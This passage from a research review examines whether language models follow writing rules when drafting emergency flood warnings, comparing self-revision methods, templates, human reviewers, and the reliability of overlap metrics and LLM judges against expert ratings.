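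Eliav also compared putting the rules in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, with putting them in the user's message. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's message worked 6.6 points better for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8.7 points worse for Gemini 3.5 Flash. There was no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. An office would have to test both positions on its own model.

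A rule's position in the list can also matter. GPT-4o mini followed the first eight of Kutomanov's rules about equally well, but for the 65th to the 128th, the odds of a correct replacement were about a third of those for the first rule. Earlier work that Kutomanov reviews found that some other models do better with the end of a list than the beginning. In another experiment from that review, researchers spread requirements through conversations of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22.3 points, which means that much of the difficulty was in finding them again.

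A typical emergency guideline shouldn't be too long for a current model to handle. Eliav tested recall of facts about invented places and creatures, not obedience to rules. All five models were nearly perfect up to about 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% of the facts from plain text, but 82% to 87% from the other three formats. The *CrisiText* prompts were far shorter than that. Distraction by a long prompt could still be a cause of the Bulgarian failures, because the small Llama model that produced them is much weaker than the models Eliav tested.

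### What carries over to a short warning

The rule-count experiments all use artificial tasks, and so does *RuleWeaver*, even though its rules began as real ones. Some rules, such as avoiding the letter "e", would serve no purpose in a flood warning. A program can score compliance with artificial rules exactly, but they leave out rules that call for judgement.

A warning probably has to satisfy between 10 and 20 rules, counting the five elements, the length limit, the order and the advice on wording. Models tend to follow many of these without being told, such as naming the hazard and writing in clear sentences. That should make a warning easier to write than one of Eliav's essays with the same number of rules. But a 360-character limit leaves far less room, and the off-the-shelf Llama in *CrisiText* overran its limit when it was given guidelines.

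The exact limits are probably out of date, because none of the rule-count experiments includes a model released in the autumn of 2026. Vasileva's results show how quickly the limits can rise. GPT-5.2 fell below half with two rules, GPT-5.4 Pro with three and GPT-5.5 with seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell below half with two, Opus 4.6 with three and Opus 4.7 with six. Newer models may well follow 20 ordinary rules in almost every warning, but they still can't obey two rules that contradict each other.

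## Does checking and rewriting a draft improve compliance?

Checking and rewriting a draft can improve compliance, but rewriting also breaks rules that the draft had followed. The clearest gains come from tests in which nearly every draft was faulty, and a good model's flood warnings shouldn't be faulty that often. The only experiment on warnings used drafts with deliberate faults.

A model can write a draft, check it against the rules and then revise it, instead of having to follow every rule the first time. This is promising because models identify good advice more often than they produce it. Checking whether the Millbrook warning tells people to stay off bridges could reveal that the instruction is missing, even if the first draft didn't follow the rule. But checking can't help if the search never retrieved the rule or if a 90-character alert has no room for the instruction.

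### Repairing spoiled warnings

Gonella and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to turn the spoiled *CrisiText* warnings back into the reference messages. Equal numbers of the spoiled warnings had flawed advice, sensational language, or both. The editor was given only the spoiled warning, without FEMA's instructions or the chain of events, so it had to learn from examples what a good warning looks like.

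The table gives ROUGE-1 scores against the reference messages.

| Fault in the draft | Before editing | Off-the-shelf editor | Trained editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 0.359 | 0.292 | 0.405 |
| Bad tone | 0.346 | 0.301 | 0.388 |
| Both | 0.266 | 0.270 | 0.380 |

The off-the-shelf model's lower scores don't prove that it made the warnings worse. GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts with wrong advice under nearly the same instructions on length, location and tone as the references, so the two already shared much of their wording. Llama could have corrected the advice and still scored lower by rephrasing the rest. Some of the trained editor's gain probably comes from learning GPT-4o-mini's style. For drafts with wrong advice, its BLEU score rose only slightly, from 0.141 to 0.152.

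The automatic judge preferred the trained editor's messages to the spoiled drafts 94% of the time on tone and 84.67% of the time on instructions. In another 13% of the comparisons on instructions, it preferred drafts that had a bad tone but still contained advice drawn from FEMA's text. The editor may have replaced some of that sound advice with something worse. But the judge had also preferred such drafts to the reference messages 26% of the time, so part of this result could be noise.

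The faults were also easier to catch than real ones, because an editor could often spot them in the message itself. When Llama wrote its own warnings, it sometimes described the wrong event or invented a street. An editor can't tell from the draft alone that the warning should no longer be about the explosion, or that the office isn't on the Cours Mirabeau.

The trained editor's best score, 0.405, is also below the 0.435 that the same model scored when trained to write warnings directly from the events. An office with the *CrisiText* data would therefore do better to train a model to write warnings first. The editor might still improve that model's warnings, but Gonella and colleagues tested it only on the spoiled warnings.

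### Editing in rounds

Calleja, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *Text Adaptation to Plain Language and Easy Read via Automatic Post-Editing Cycles*, did put guidelines in front of the editor. They entered the same Spanish competition as the Cardiff team, also using Llama-3.1-8B. Their system starts with a draft simplification and repeats these steps:

1. The model receives the original text, the current version, the guidelines and five examples of similar texts that people have simplified.
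2. It lists problems with the current version and writes a new one.
3. A program measures the new version's readability and its similarity in meaning to the original, then averages the two.
4. The new version replaces the current one only if the average has risen.

The system always runs five rounds. A failed round doesn't end the process, because the model samples at a temperature of 0.8 and may produce something better next time.

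On texts held back for development, editing raised the readability of the better plain-language drafts from 65.4 to 72.3, with almost no change in similarity of meaning. The human-written versions scored 60.9 for readability. In the competition, the system had the highest readability on both tasks. Calleja and colleagues also averaged readability with similarity, and by that measure their system came first of four teams in plain language and second of five in easy-to-read text. By the formula they used for the other teams, their own plain-language average should be about three points lower, but they would still come first.

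The gain in readability is unsurprising because the system keeps a new version only if it raises a score that includes readability. Neither half of that score measures whether the text follows the guidelines. The system could easily accept a rewrite that changed "higher ground" to "lower ground" if it also shortened another sentence.

Calleja and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics are limited and that expert or reader evaluation would be better. Their entry also had the lowest word overlap with the human versions in the easy-to-read task, though it may have expressed the same content well in different words.

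### Listing faults and protecting the rest

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextGuard*, tried to stop revision from damaging the good parts of a draft. Their method repeats the standing instructions and the final request before the model writes. The model then checks its draft and makes four lists: rules it followed, facts it used correctly, things it may have missed, and things it may have got wrong. For some tasks, the method uses a separate prompt to check format or the order of steps.

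The system puts suspected faults in a "fix set" and confirmed content in a "protection set". The model then revises the draft once, with instructions to change only what is in the fix set and preserve what is in the protection set. If the revision is much shorter, loses protected content or breaks the structure, the system discards it and returns the original draft.

Researchers tested whether checking and rewriting a draft improves compliance on 1,899 tasks with long instructions, averaging 16.6 requirements each. An automatic judge counted an answer as a success only if it met every requirement.

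| Method, with Qwen3.5-4B | Successes | Failures fixed | Successes broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 183 (9.64%) | – | – |
| Ordinary self-revision | 199 (10.48%) | 74 | 58 |
| *ContextGuard* without the protection set | 203 (10.7%) | 108 | 88 |
| *ContextGuard* | 263 (13.85%) | 140 | 60 |

The protection set clearly helped within *ContextGuard*. But the full method broke about as many good answers as ordinary self-revision did, and it did better because it fixed nearly twice as many bad ones. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved by a similar amount, from 10.43% to 15.80%.

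More than a third of the improvement came from the reminder before drafting rather than from checking. Without that reminder, *ContextGuard* succeeded on 12.22% of tasks. Harlow County could repeat its most important rules at the end of the prompt without building a checker.

In one printed example, the model plays the lead agent in a flood response and writes orders for field teams. The first draft missed six of 33 requirements. A new draft with the reminder missed three, and the revision met all 33. The model did worse on only one of the 18 kinds of task, instructional procedures, where its success rate fell from 14.0% (eight tasks) to 5.3% (three tasks).

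Another example shows how a revision can meet every requirement and still be bad. A user wanted a peanut butter pie in under five minutes, and the instructions banned peanuts and dairy. The draft used sunflower seed butter and honey but needed an hour in the fridge. The revision passed all 15 requirements, but it was an unappetizing "3-Minute Strawberry Jam Pie" for six people, made by pouring jam, sugar and a quarter cup of almond milk into a pie shell.

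The model removed the honey even though it was in the protection set. The protection set is only an instruction in a prompt, so a model can ignore it. A revision of the Millbrook warning could likewise add the end time but drop "Move to higher ground". A program should therefore check the revised warning for essential words and length, even if it has already checked the draft.

### When to leave a draft alone

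Whether it makes sense to revise every draft depends on how many drafts are faulty. If *p* is the share of faulty drafts, *r* is the share of those that revision fixes, and *b* is the share of good drafts that it breaks, revising everything helps only if

*p* > *b* / (*b* + *r*)

Jin and colleagues' method fixed 140 of 1,716 faulty drafts (8.2%) but broke 60 of 183 compliant ones (32.8%). At those rates, revision raises compliance only when more than 80% of drafts are faulty. The method helped in their study because about 90% of the drafts were faulty. If 70% of a county's drafts already complied fully, the same rates would lower that share to about 50%.

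The real rates for flood warnings would probably be better, because warnings are short, a current model is much stronger than Qwen3.5-4B, and some of the 60 losses may come from the new first draft or from inconsistent judging. But small faults aren't necessarily easy to fix. Even when the first draft missed only one requirement, *ContextGuard* produced a fully compliant answer 28% of the time.

A better approach is to decide first whether a draft needs work. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) does this for financial questions. A model makes five yes/no judgements about broad kinds of error in the draft, without editing it. A simple statistical model uses these judgements to estimate how much the draft has missed. If the estimate is below a break-even point, the system returns the draft unchanged.

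The *CrisiText* editor had no such step, and it was trained only on faulty drafts. With no examples of leaving a good warning unchanged, it might well rewrite one that was ready to send.

### Templates and human reviewers

Templates remove much of the need for checking because experts check the wording before the emergency. Fire Adapted Network gives a wildfire alert with blanks for the police department, the fire's location, its direction and a source of updates. The fixed text, which includes the consequences and "EVACUATE NOW", is 228 characters long, leaving 132 for the details. A writer in a hurry can't forget the protective action or use an obscure abbreviation for it.

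FEMA has a more flexible version, the Message Design Dashboard. According to FEMA's *IPAWS Message Design Dashboard Now Available*, officials enter the facts of an emergency and the software drafts a 90-character and a 360-character alert, using vetted content for more than 50 hazards. In *The Message Design Dashboard*, Sutton, Olson and Cain (2024) describe building it around the contents of *The Warning Lexicon*. In *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025) conclude from their experiment with New Yorkers that authorities should use a standard format. Sutton co-designed the dashboard, so an independent test would be useful.

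A warning built from a template can still be wrong. "EVACUATE NOW" is bad advice if the fire has cut off the only road out, and the right template can be filled in with the wrong street. A language model could help by suggesting a template and filling in the blanks. It would have far less text to get wrong than in a free rewrite, so this approach is worth comparing directly with free drafting.

A human reviewer can catch the widest range of faults, but only with access to the facts. Fadurudeen's weather study began when an assistant said there were no active alerts, although the National Weather Service had issued two. A reviewer would have needed to see the live alerts to catch this mistake, because nothing in the draft or the writing rules would have revealed it.

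Reviewers also miss errors. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts* (2026) studied beginners who revised AI-written descriptions of video for blind viewers. Most left some subtle errors in place, and errors about where things were in a scene were especially hard to spot. Some added details that the video didn't support. One added a missing action to the description of a scene from *Tangled* but still called Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft had. Emergency officials know their own area better than these beginners knew the task, but when tired and rushed they could just as easily accept a plausible but wrong street name.

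| Method | Can catch or prevent | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained editor that sees only the draft | Sensational wording, advice that doesn't suit the hazard | Wrong event or place, missing facts |
| Editing for readability | Long words and sentences | Clear but dangerous advice |
| Model audit against the guideline | Missing elements, advice that contradicts the guideline | Errors in the facts it was given, faults outside its rules |
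| Template | Missing elements, jargon, excessive length | Wrong template, wrong details in the blanks |
| Human reviewer with the facts | Faults of any kind, including poor judgement | Subtle errors in a plausible draft |

Experts have limited time, so it makes sense to send them the riskiest drafts. In *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation*, Moreno and Martínez (2026) propose checklists based on plain-language standards, with rules that call in an expert when an automatic check finds a problem. They haven't tested the whole system. They also report that the choice of reviewer matters. Older adults rejected all the suggested replacements for a difficult word 16.6% of the time, compared with 7.6% for people with intellectual disabilities.

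### The cost in time

*ContextGuard* needs at least three model calls (draft, audit and revision), and the Spanish system needs six. Jin and colleagues don't report running times. Calleja and colleagues think their method is better suited to text that nobody needs immediately. For example, there is time to put a leaflet on preparing for floods through five rounds of editing and a panel of readers.

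The time a model takes to write and audit a short warning may be tolerable. At 100 tokens a second, a model would write the full Millbrook warning in about a second and a 1,000-token audit in another ten. A model that reasons at length would take longer, and a person would probably need a minute or more to check the draft against the latest reports. Programs can check length and banned abbreviations almost instantly, without risk of changing the text.

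FEMA tells authorities to save templates in advance because this moves most of the work to before the emergency. A half-minute delay could matter a great deal for a tornado already on the ground, though it probably matters little for a flood that will last until eleven. The county could also set a deadline for revision and use an approved template if the revised warning isn't ready.

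## Can automatic scores stand in for expert judgement?

Automatic scores can detect large differences between messages, but nobody has shown that they can replace experts when the differences are small, as they often are between a model with guidelines and the same model without them. Overlap metrics are the least reliable and can give wrong advice high scores. Automatic judges do better, but most of their reported agreement with people comes from easy comparisons or from experts with biases of their own.

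### Wrong advice with a higher score

Gonella and colleagues' results provide a good test of overlap metrics, although they didn't present them that way. The table compares their scores for the deliberately spoiled warnings with those for an off-the-shelf Llama using their best prompt and for a fine-tuned Llama.

| Warnings | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, best prompt | 0.305 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.675 |
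| GPT-4o-mini, wrong advice on purpose | 0.359 | 0.168 | 0.141 | 0.695 |
| GPT-4o-mini, alarming tone on purpose | 0.346 | 0.131 | 0.087 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini, both faults | 0.266 | 0.092 | 0.066 | 0.619 |
| Llama, fine-tuned, plain | 0.435 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.757 |

The warnings with wrong advice beat the prompted Llama on all four scores. Only the warnings with both faults scored lower.

This comparison needs matching test sets, and the paper doesn't say whether they match. It describes one data split, with 10% kept for testing, so all the rows probably come from the same pool of about 10,000 warnings, but each spoiled row may cover a different part of it. If the researchers scored at least a few hundred warnings per row, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.054 in ROUGE-1, though a different mix of hazards could contribute.

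The table shows that a high score is no evidence of safe advice, but it doesn't prove that the metrics ranked the two groups wrongly. The prompted Llama often warned about the wrong event, which can be as bad as wrong advice, and nobody asked experts to compare the two groups directly.

The likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini wrote both the spoiled warnings and the references, so they share a style. That style alone gives warnings with bad advice about 40% of the ROUGE-1 gain that Llama got from fine-tuning, and nearly 60% of the BLEU gain.

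The references are circular because GPT-4o-mini wrote them with the guidelines in its prompt. The scores therefore measure how well Llama imitates GPT-4o-mini. A current model that wrote better warnings in its own style would lose points for not matching the references.

### Would human references help?

Having people write the references removes the circularity, but it doesn't make the metrics a reliable substitute for expert judgement. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to rewrite medical abstracts for the public. In 2023 the organisers collected four human-written versions of each of 400 abstracts, so that a system could match any of several good wordings. Science-writing experts then rated the systems' versions of 40 of the abstracts for simplicity and accuracy.

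The table shows five of the systems, with every score out of 100. SARI, a metric designed for simplification, also checks which words a system keeps, adds or deletes when it rewrites the original.

| System | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | SARI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, organisers' baseline | 29.0 | 53.3 | 35.9 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4 with one example | 42.4 | 60.9 | 39.5 | 91.9 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 13B | 58.5 | 71.8 | 44.7 | 91.9 |
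| BART, an older model | 42.1 | 60.2 | 40.6 | 78.9 |
| BioBART, without fine-tuning | 30.3 | 46.2 | 34.5 | 20.4 |

BLEU ranks the system that the experts rated worst above the one they rated best. The experts rated GPT-3.5 and the fine-tuned Llama almost equally, but BLEU gave Llama twice the score. Llama had been trained on similar human rewrites, while GPT-3.5 had no training on the competition's data and used its own wording.

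The comparison between GPT-4 and BART is more worrying, because their overlap scores are nearly identical but the experts rated GPT-4 higher by 13 points. Much of that gap came from accuracy. GPT-4 scored 88 for explaining technical terms correctly and 91 for faithfulness to the source, while BART scored 64 and 71. An official choosing between them by ROUGE would have seen no reason to avoid BART, even though it got more facts wrong.

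Ondov and colleagues found that, across all the systems, metrics based on shared words generally correlated poorly with the experts' ratings. The two metrics designed for simplification did worst. One team in the 2024 competition described its entry as "high sari score but mediocre quality sentences", and the experts ranked it last of 19. By then the organisers had stopped commissioning references and were spending the money on more expert ratings.

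BERTScore correlated much better with expert judgement on both simplicity and accuracy. But it still scored the warnings that gave wrong advice above those from the prompted Llama, and its scores did not reflect the failures in *CrisiLangs*. At the temperature the annotators liked best, the Bulgarian warnings scored 0.912 without guidelines and 0.911 with them, although the annotator had rejected every candidate for 13 events with guidelines. ROUGE-L was slightly higher with guidelines.

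### What the *CrisiText* judge was tested on

An automatic judge should detect wrong advice that overlap metrics miss. The *CrisiText* judge agreed with people in 83.33% of cases (kappa 0.65), but this test was much easier than the task Gonella and colleagues later used the judge for.

The crowd workers compared only 30 pairs of messages, a number the researchers took from an online guide to automatic judges. Every pair included a spoiled message. Twenty-four pairs were about attacks and six were about a hurricane. None covered tornadoes or winter weather, two of the three hazards on which the judge later compared models with and without guidelines. If 83.33% means 25 of the 30 pairs, the true rate could be from about 66% to 93%.

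The kappa is also less impressive than it looks, because it depends on how the choices were recorded. It is based on chance agreement of about 52%, which is what we'd expect if the researchers compared choices of "message A" or "message B" in shuffled order. If they had recorded the same choices as "reference" or "spoiled", and people and the judge had each picked the reference 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 82%, and 83.33% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.07.

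Both ways of counting are valid. The first shows that the judge, like people, can usually spot the better message when one of the two is bad. The second measures whether the judge and people make the same exceptions, which matters more when both messages are decent. The published figures give little reason to think they do.

Most of the judge's later comparisons were between decent systems, such as two fine-tuned models that differed only in whether the prompt contained FEMA's instructions. Suppose experts would prefer one system's warnings 60% of the time, and the judge agrees with them on a random 60% of these harder pairs. It would then pick that system's warnings only 52% of the time:

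0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Even with 600 comparisons, that would be indistinguishable from a tie, so the near-ties in *CrisiText* are weak evidence that the guidelines made no difference.

Random mistakes pull results towards 50%, so they can't explain why models with guidelines won 63% to 74% of comparisons on held-out hazards, but a consistent bias could. The judge was given FEMA's text, and might have picked warnings that repeated FEMA's phrases over equally good warnings worded differently. I expect most of the judge's preference for models with guidelines to reflect better advice, but expert ratings of a sample of those pairs would be far more convincing than the original 30.

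The judge and the people also had trouble rating tone and advice separately. When a warning's only fault was an alarming tone, its advice still came from FEMA's text, so raters comparing advice should have been split about evenly, but people preferred the reference's advice 80% of the time and the judge 74%. When only the advice was spoiled, people preferred the reference's tone 87% of the time and the judge 89%. Some of these preferences may be sound, since GPT-4o-mini could have chosen less useful FEMA advice when writing sensationally. But they suggest that one obvious fault lowers a message's rating on everything, so the scores for tone and advice aren't fully independent.

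Agreement with crowd workers is weak evidence that an automatic score can stand in for expert judgement. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared the summary ratings of crowd workers and two automatic judges with those of experts. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On whether a summary was consistent with its source, the crowd's alpha with the experts was −0.35, while that of Gemma 3, one of the judges, was 0.65. The crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion, whatever scores the experts gave. *CrisiText* strengthened its check by using two experts as well as crowd workers, but the experts too compared only reference messages with spoiled ones.

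### Experts who could tell which answers used the guideline

The German mouth cancer study tested its judge, Claude Sonnet 5, on more realistic material. Vollmer and colleagues had the judge and three surgeons score the same 650 answers. The judge's scores and the surgeons' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81, where 1 means that both put the answers in exactly the same order. The judge came within one point of the surgeons 95.7% of the time. It flagged hallucinations in 18.2% of answers, and the surgeons flagged them in 16.5%.

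The surgeons weren't supposed to know which answers had used the guideline. In an earlier round, citations had revealed this, because the system with the guideline cited it in 89% of its answers. The researchers therefore wrote a program to remove the citations and had the surgeons score the answers again. They also asked the surgeons to guess which answers had used the guideline, and the surgeons were right 98.5% of the time.

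Even with citations removed, the answers contained other clues to whether the model had been given the guideline. Answers written with it were usually much shorter, and Vollmer and colleagues suspect that experts also recognised them because they were better grounded in the source. If so, editing the answers to hide this clue would also hide the improvement that the study was meant to measure.

Once the experts know the condition, agreement with them can't show that the judge is unbiased. Suppose the guideline made no difference to accuracy, but the experts gave an extra half-point to any answer that looked as if it came from the guideline. If the judge also added half a point for the same features, both sets of scores would show a half-point gain even though accuracy hadn't improved. The nearly equal gains in the judge's and experts' scores in the actual study are therefore not two independent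 confirmations.

Vollmer and colleagues say this plainly, and they rank their evidence by how little it depends on anyone's opinion:

1. Measures that a program calculates from the search logs, such as how often the search found the right section. The share of answers with a citation that matched the retrieved text rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model.
2. The judge's yes/no verdict on whether an answer contained a hallucination.
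3. The judge's accuracy scores from 1 to 5, along with the experts' ratings.

The order makes sense as a ranking of independence, but the measures at the top are the weakest evidence of whether the answers were right. A model that never received the retrieved text can't cite a place in it, so the starting figure of 0% was guaranteed. An answer can also cite the right section and misstate it. The log measures show that the system worked as designed and that a doctor could check its sources.

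The hallucination verdict is the most persuasive evidence that the answers improved. The fall from 42% to 4% is hard to attribute to the judge favouring certain kinds of answer, and after adjustment for length, the odds of a hallucination were still 94% lower with the guideline. However, the judge compared each answer with a reference answer taken from the guideline, so it might have counted a recommendation that was standard in another country as a contradiction when a model answered without the guideline. Checking a sample of the flagged claims by hand would show how often this happened.

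### A judge that was also a contestant

In the anaesthesia study, GPT-5.2 judged the answers, including some it had written. Széll and colleagues acknowledge that a model may score its own writing too highly. This is a serious problem for their finding that models beat experts, because the experts' answers were the only ones that didn't come from an OpenAI model. It matters less for the effect of guidelines, because GPT-4o wrote its answers both with and without them, so any bias towards its style should mostly cancel out.

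The judge also tended to prefer whichever answer it saw second. The researchers had it compare answers that the same model had written to the same question under the same conditions, so neither position should have had an advantage. The second answer won 179 of the 269 comparisons in which the judge picked a winner. The size of the bias varied, with the first answer's share of wins ranging from 24% to 42%.

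Széll and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers in the comparisons with experts, so this bias shouldn't consistently help either side. But the judge saw each pair in only one order, which could have decided the result when two answers were close, and GPT-4o's entire gain from the guidelines was 12 wins out of 102. Running each pair in both orders and counting a reversed verdict as a tie would have removed most of this problem with little extra work.

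The judge never rated a model and an expert as tied, although ties were allowed, but it rated two answers from the same model as tied 47% of the time. The differences between models and experts may have been larger, or style may have influenced its choices. Two anaesthesia reviewers read answers to five of the questions without knowing who wrote them. They found the models' answers more complete and better structured, and said the clinicians more often left out details from the guideline. This gives the judge's ratings some support, but five hand-picked questions are not enough to validate 102 comparisons.

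### Judging one rule at a time

Asking whether a message meets each rule should leave less room for general impressions than asking which of two messages is better. *LexRubric* (2026) tested rule-by-rule marking on answers to legal questions. Qwen3.6-27B and three legal experts marked the same answers against a detailed list of criteria. The model agreed with the experts on 79.36% of items on average, with a kappa of 0.589. This implies chance agreement of about 50%, so the model couldn't have done well by marking every criterion as met.

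Agreement on four items in five may be enough to rank systems over many answers, because some errors cancel out, but it isn't enough to approve a single warning. If a warning had to satisfy ten rules and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would match an expert on all ten only about 10% of the time.

Agreement was higher in *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that AI agents show in their behaviour. Three psychologists and an automatic judge scored 1,080 items as 0, 1 or 2, and matched exactly on 91.8%. In the most common disagreement, the judge gave full credit (2) for a criterion that the psychologists scored as only partly met (1). A similarly lenient judge could give Harlow County's clipped warning full marks for "Take precautions".

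An overall agreement figure can hide such errors. Suppose 95 of 100 flood warnings recommend the right action and five send people to the basement. A judge that marks the advice as correct every time agrees with the experts on 95% of the warnings but misses all five dangerous ones. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects, for each checklist item. It also warns that errors that occur together can raise a common measure of reliability, which can make a consistently wrong judge look dependable.

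A language model judge may not need a separate call for each rule on a checklist. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models with the same specialised scoring model on chemistry answers, asking the language models to check either one criterion at a time or the whole list. The gap between each language model and the scoring model changed by about two points at most. With the whole list, one language model did slightly worse and two did slightly better.

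The wording of the list may matter more. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this kind of judging, reports that typical examples make judges more consistent with people, while too much complexity makes them less so. Judges of safety are also sensitive to how a rule is phrased. One method in the survey requires the judge to cite evidence for every decision. This would suit warnings well, because a judge that has to quote the words naming the sender can't easily give credit when the message doesn't name one.

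### The limits of expert ratings

Expert judgement is a better standard than any of these scores, but most of the studies use very little of it. The cancer and anaesthesia studies each used three experts in their main comparisons, and *CrisiLangs* had only one annotator per language, so it couldn't measure agreement between annotators. It also asked each annotator to choose the message that was both better written and more compliant, so readers can't tell which quality decided a choice.

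Experts who agree with one another can still change their standards together. In the second round of the cancer study, the surgeons' ratings were almost perfectly consistent (intraclass correlation 0.965), but the average score of one system that used the guideline had risen from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78. Vollmer and colleagues attributed the rise partly to the experts' expectations and compared scores only within a round.

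Agreement also depends on what experts have to rate. Ondov and colleagues had pairs of experts rate the same three abstracts and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It was 0.88 for completeness and 0.81 for faithfulness, but only 0.17 for whether long sentences had been split up properly. The raters disagreed about output that used short sentences but too many of them, so the organisers made brevity a separate question the following year. For fluency, alpha was slightly below zero even though over 98% of the ratings were perfect scores, because alpha is not very informative when ratings vary so little.

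Finally, experts can only judge compliance with a guideline if they have it. The *CrisiText* crowd workers had FEMA's instructions and the cancer surgeons had an answer drawn from the guideline, but the anaesthetists worked from memory. An expert who rates warnings from memory may judge well whether they would keep people safe, but could easily mark one down for following a recently changed rule.
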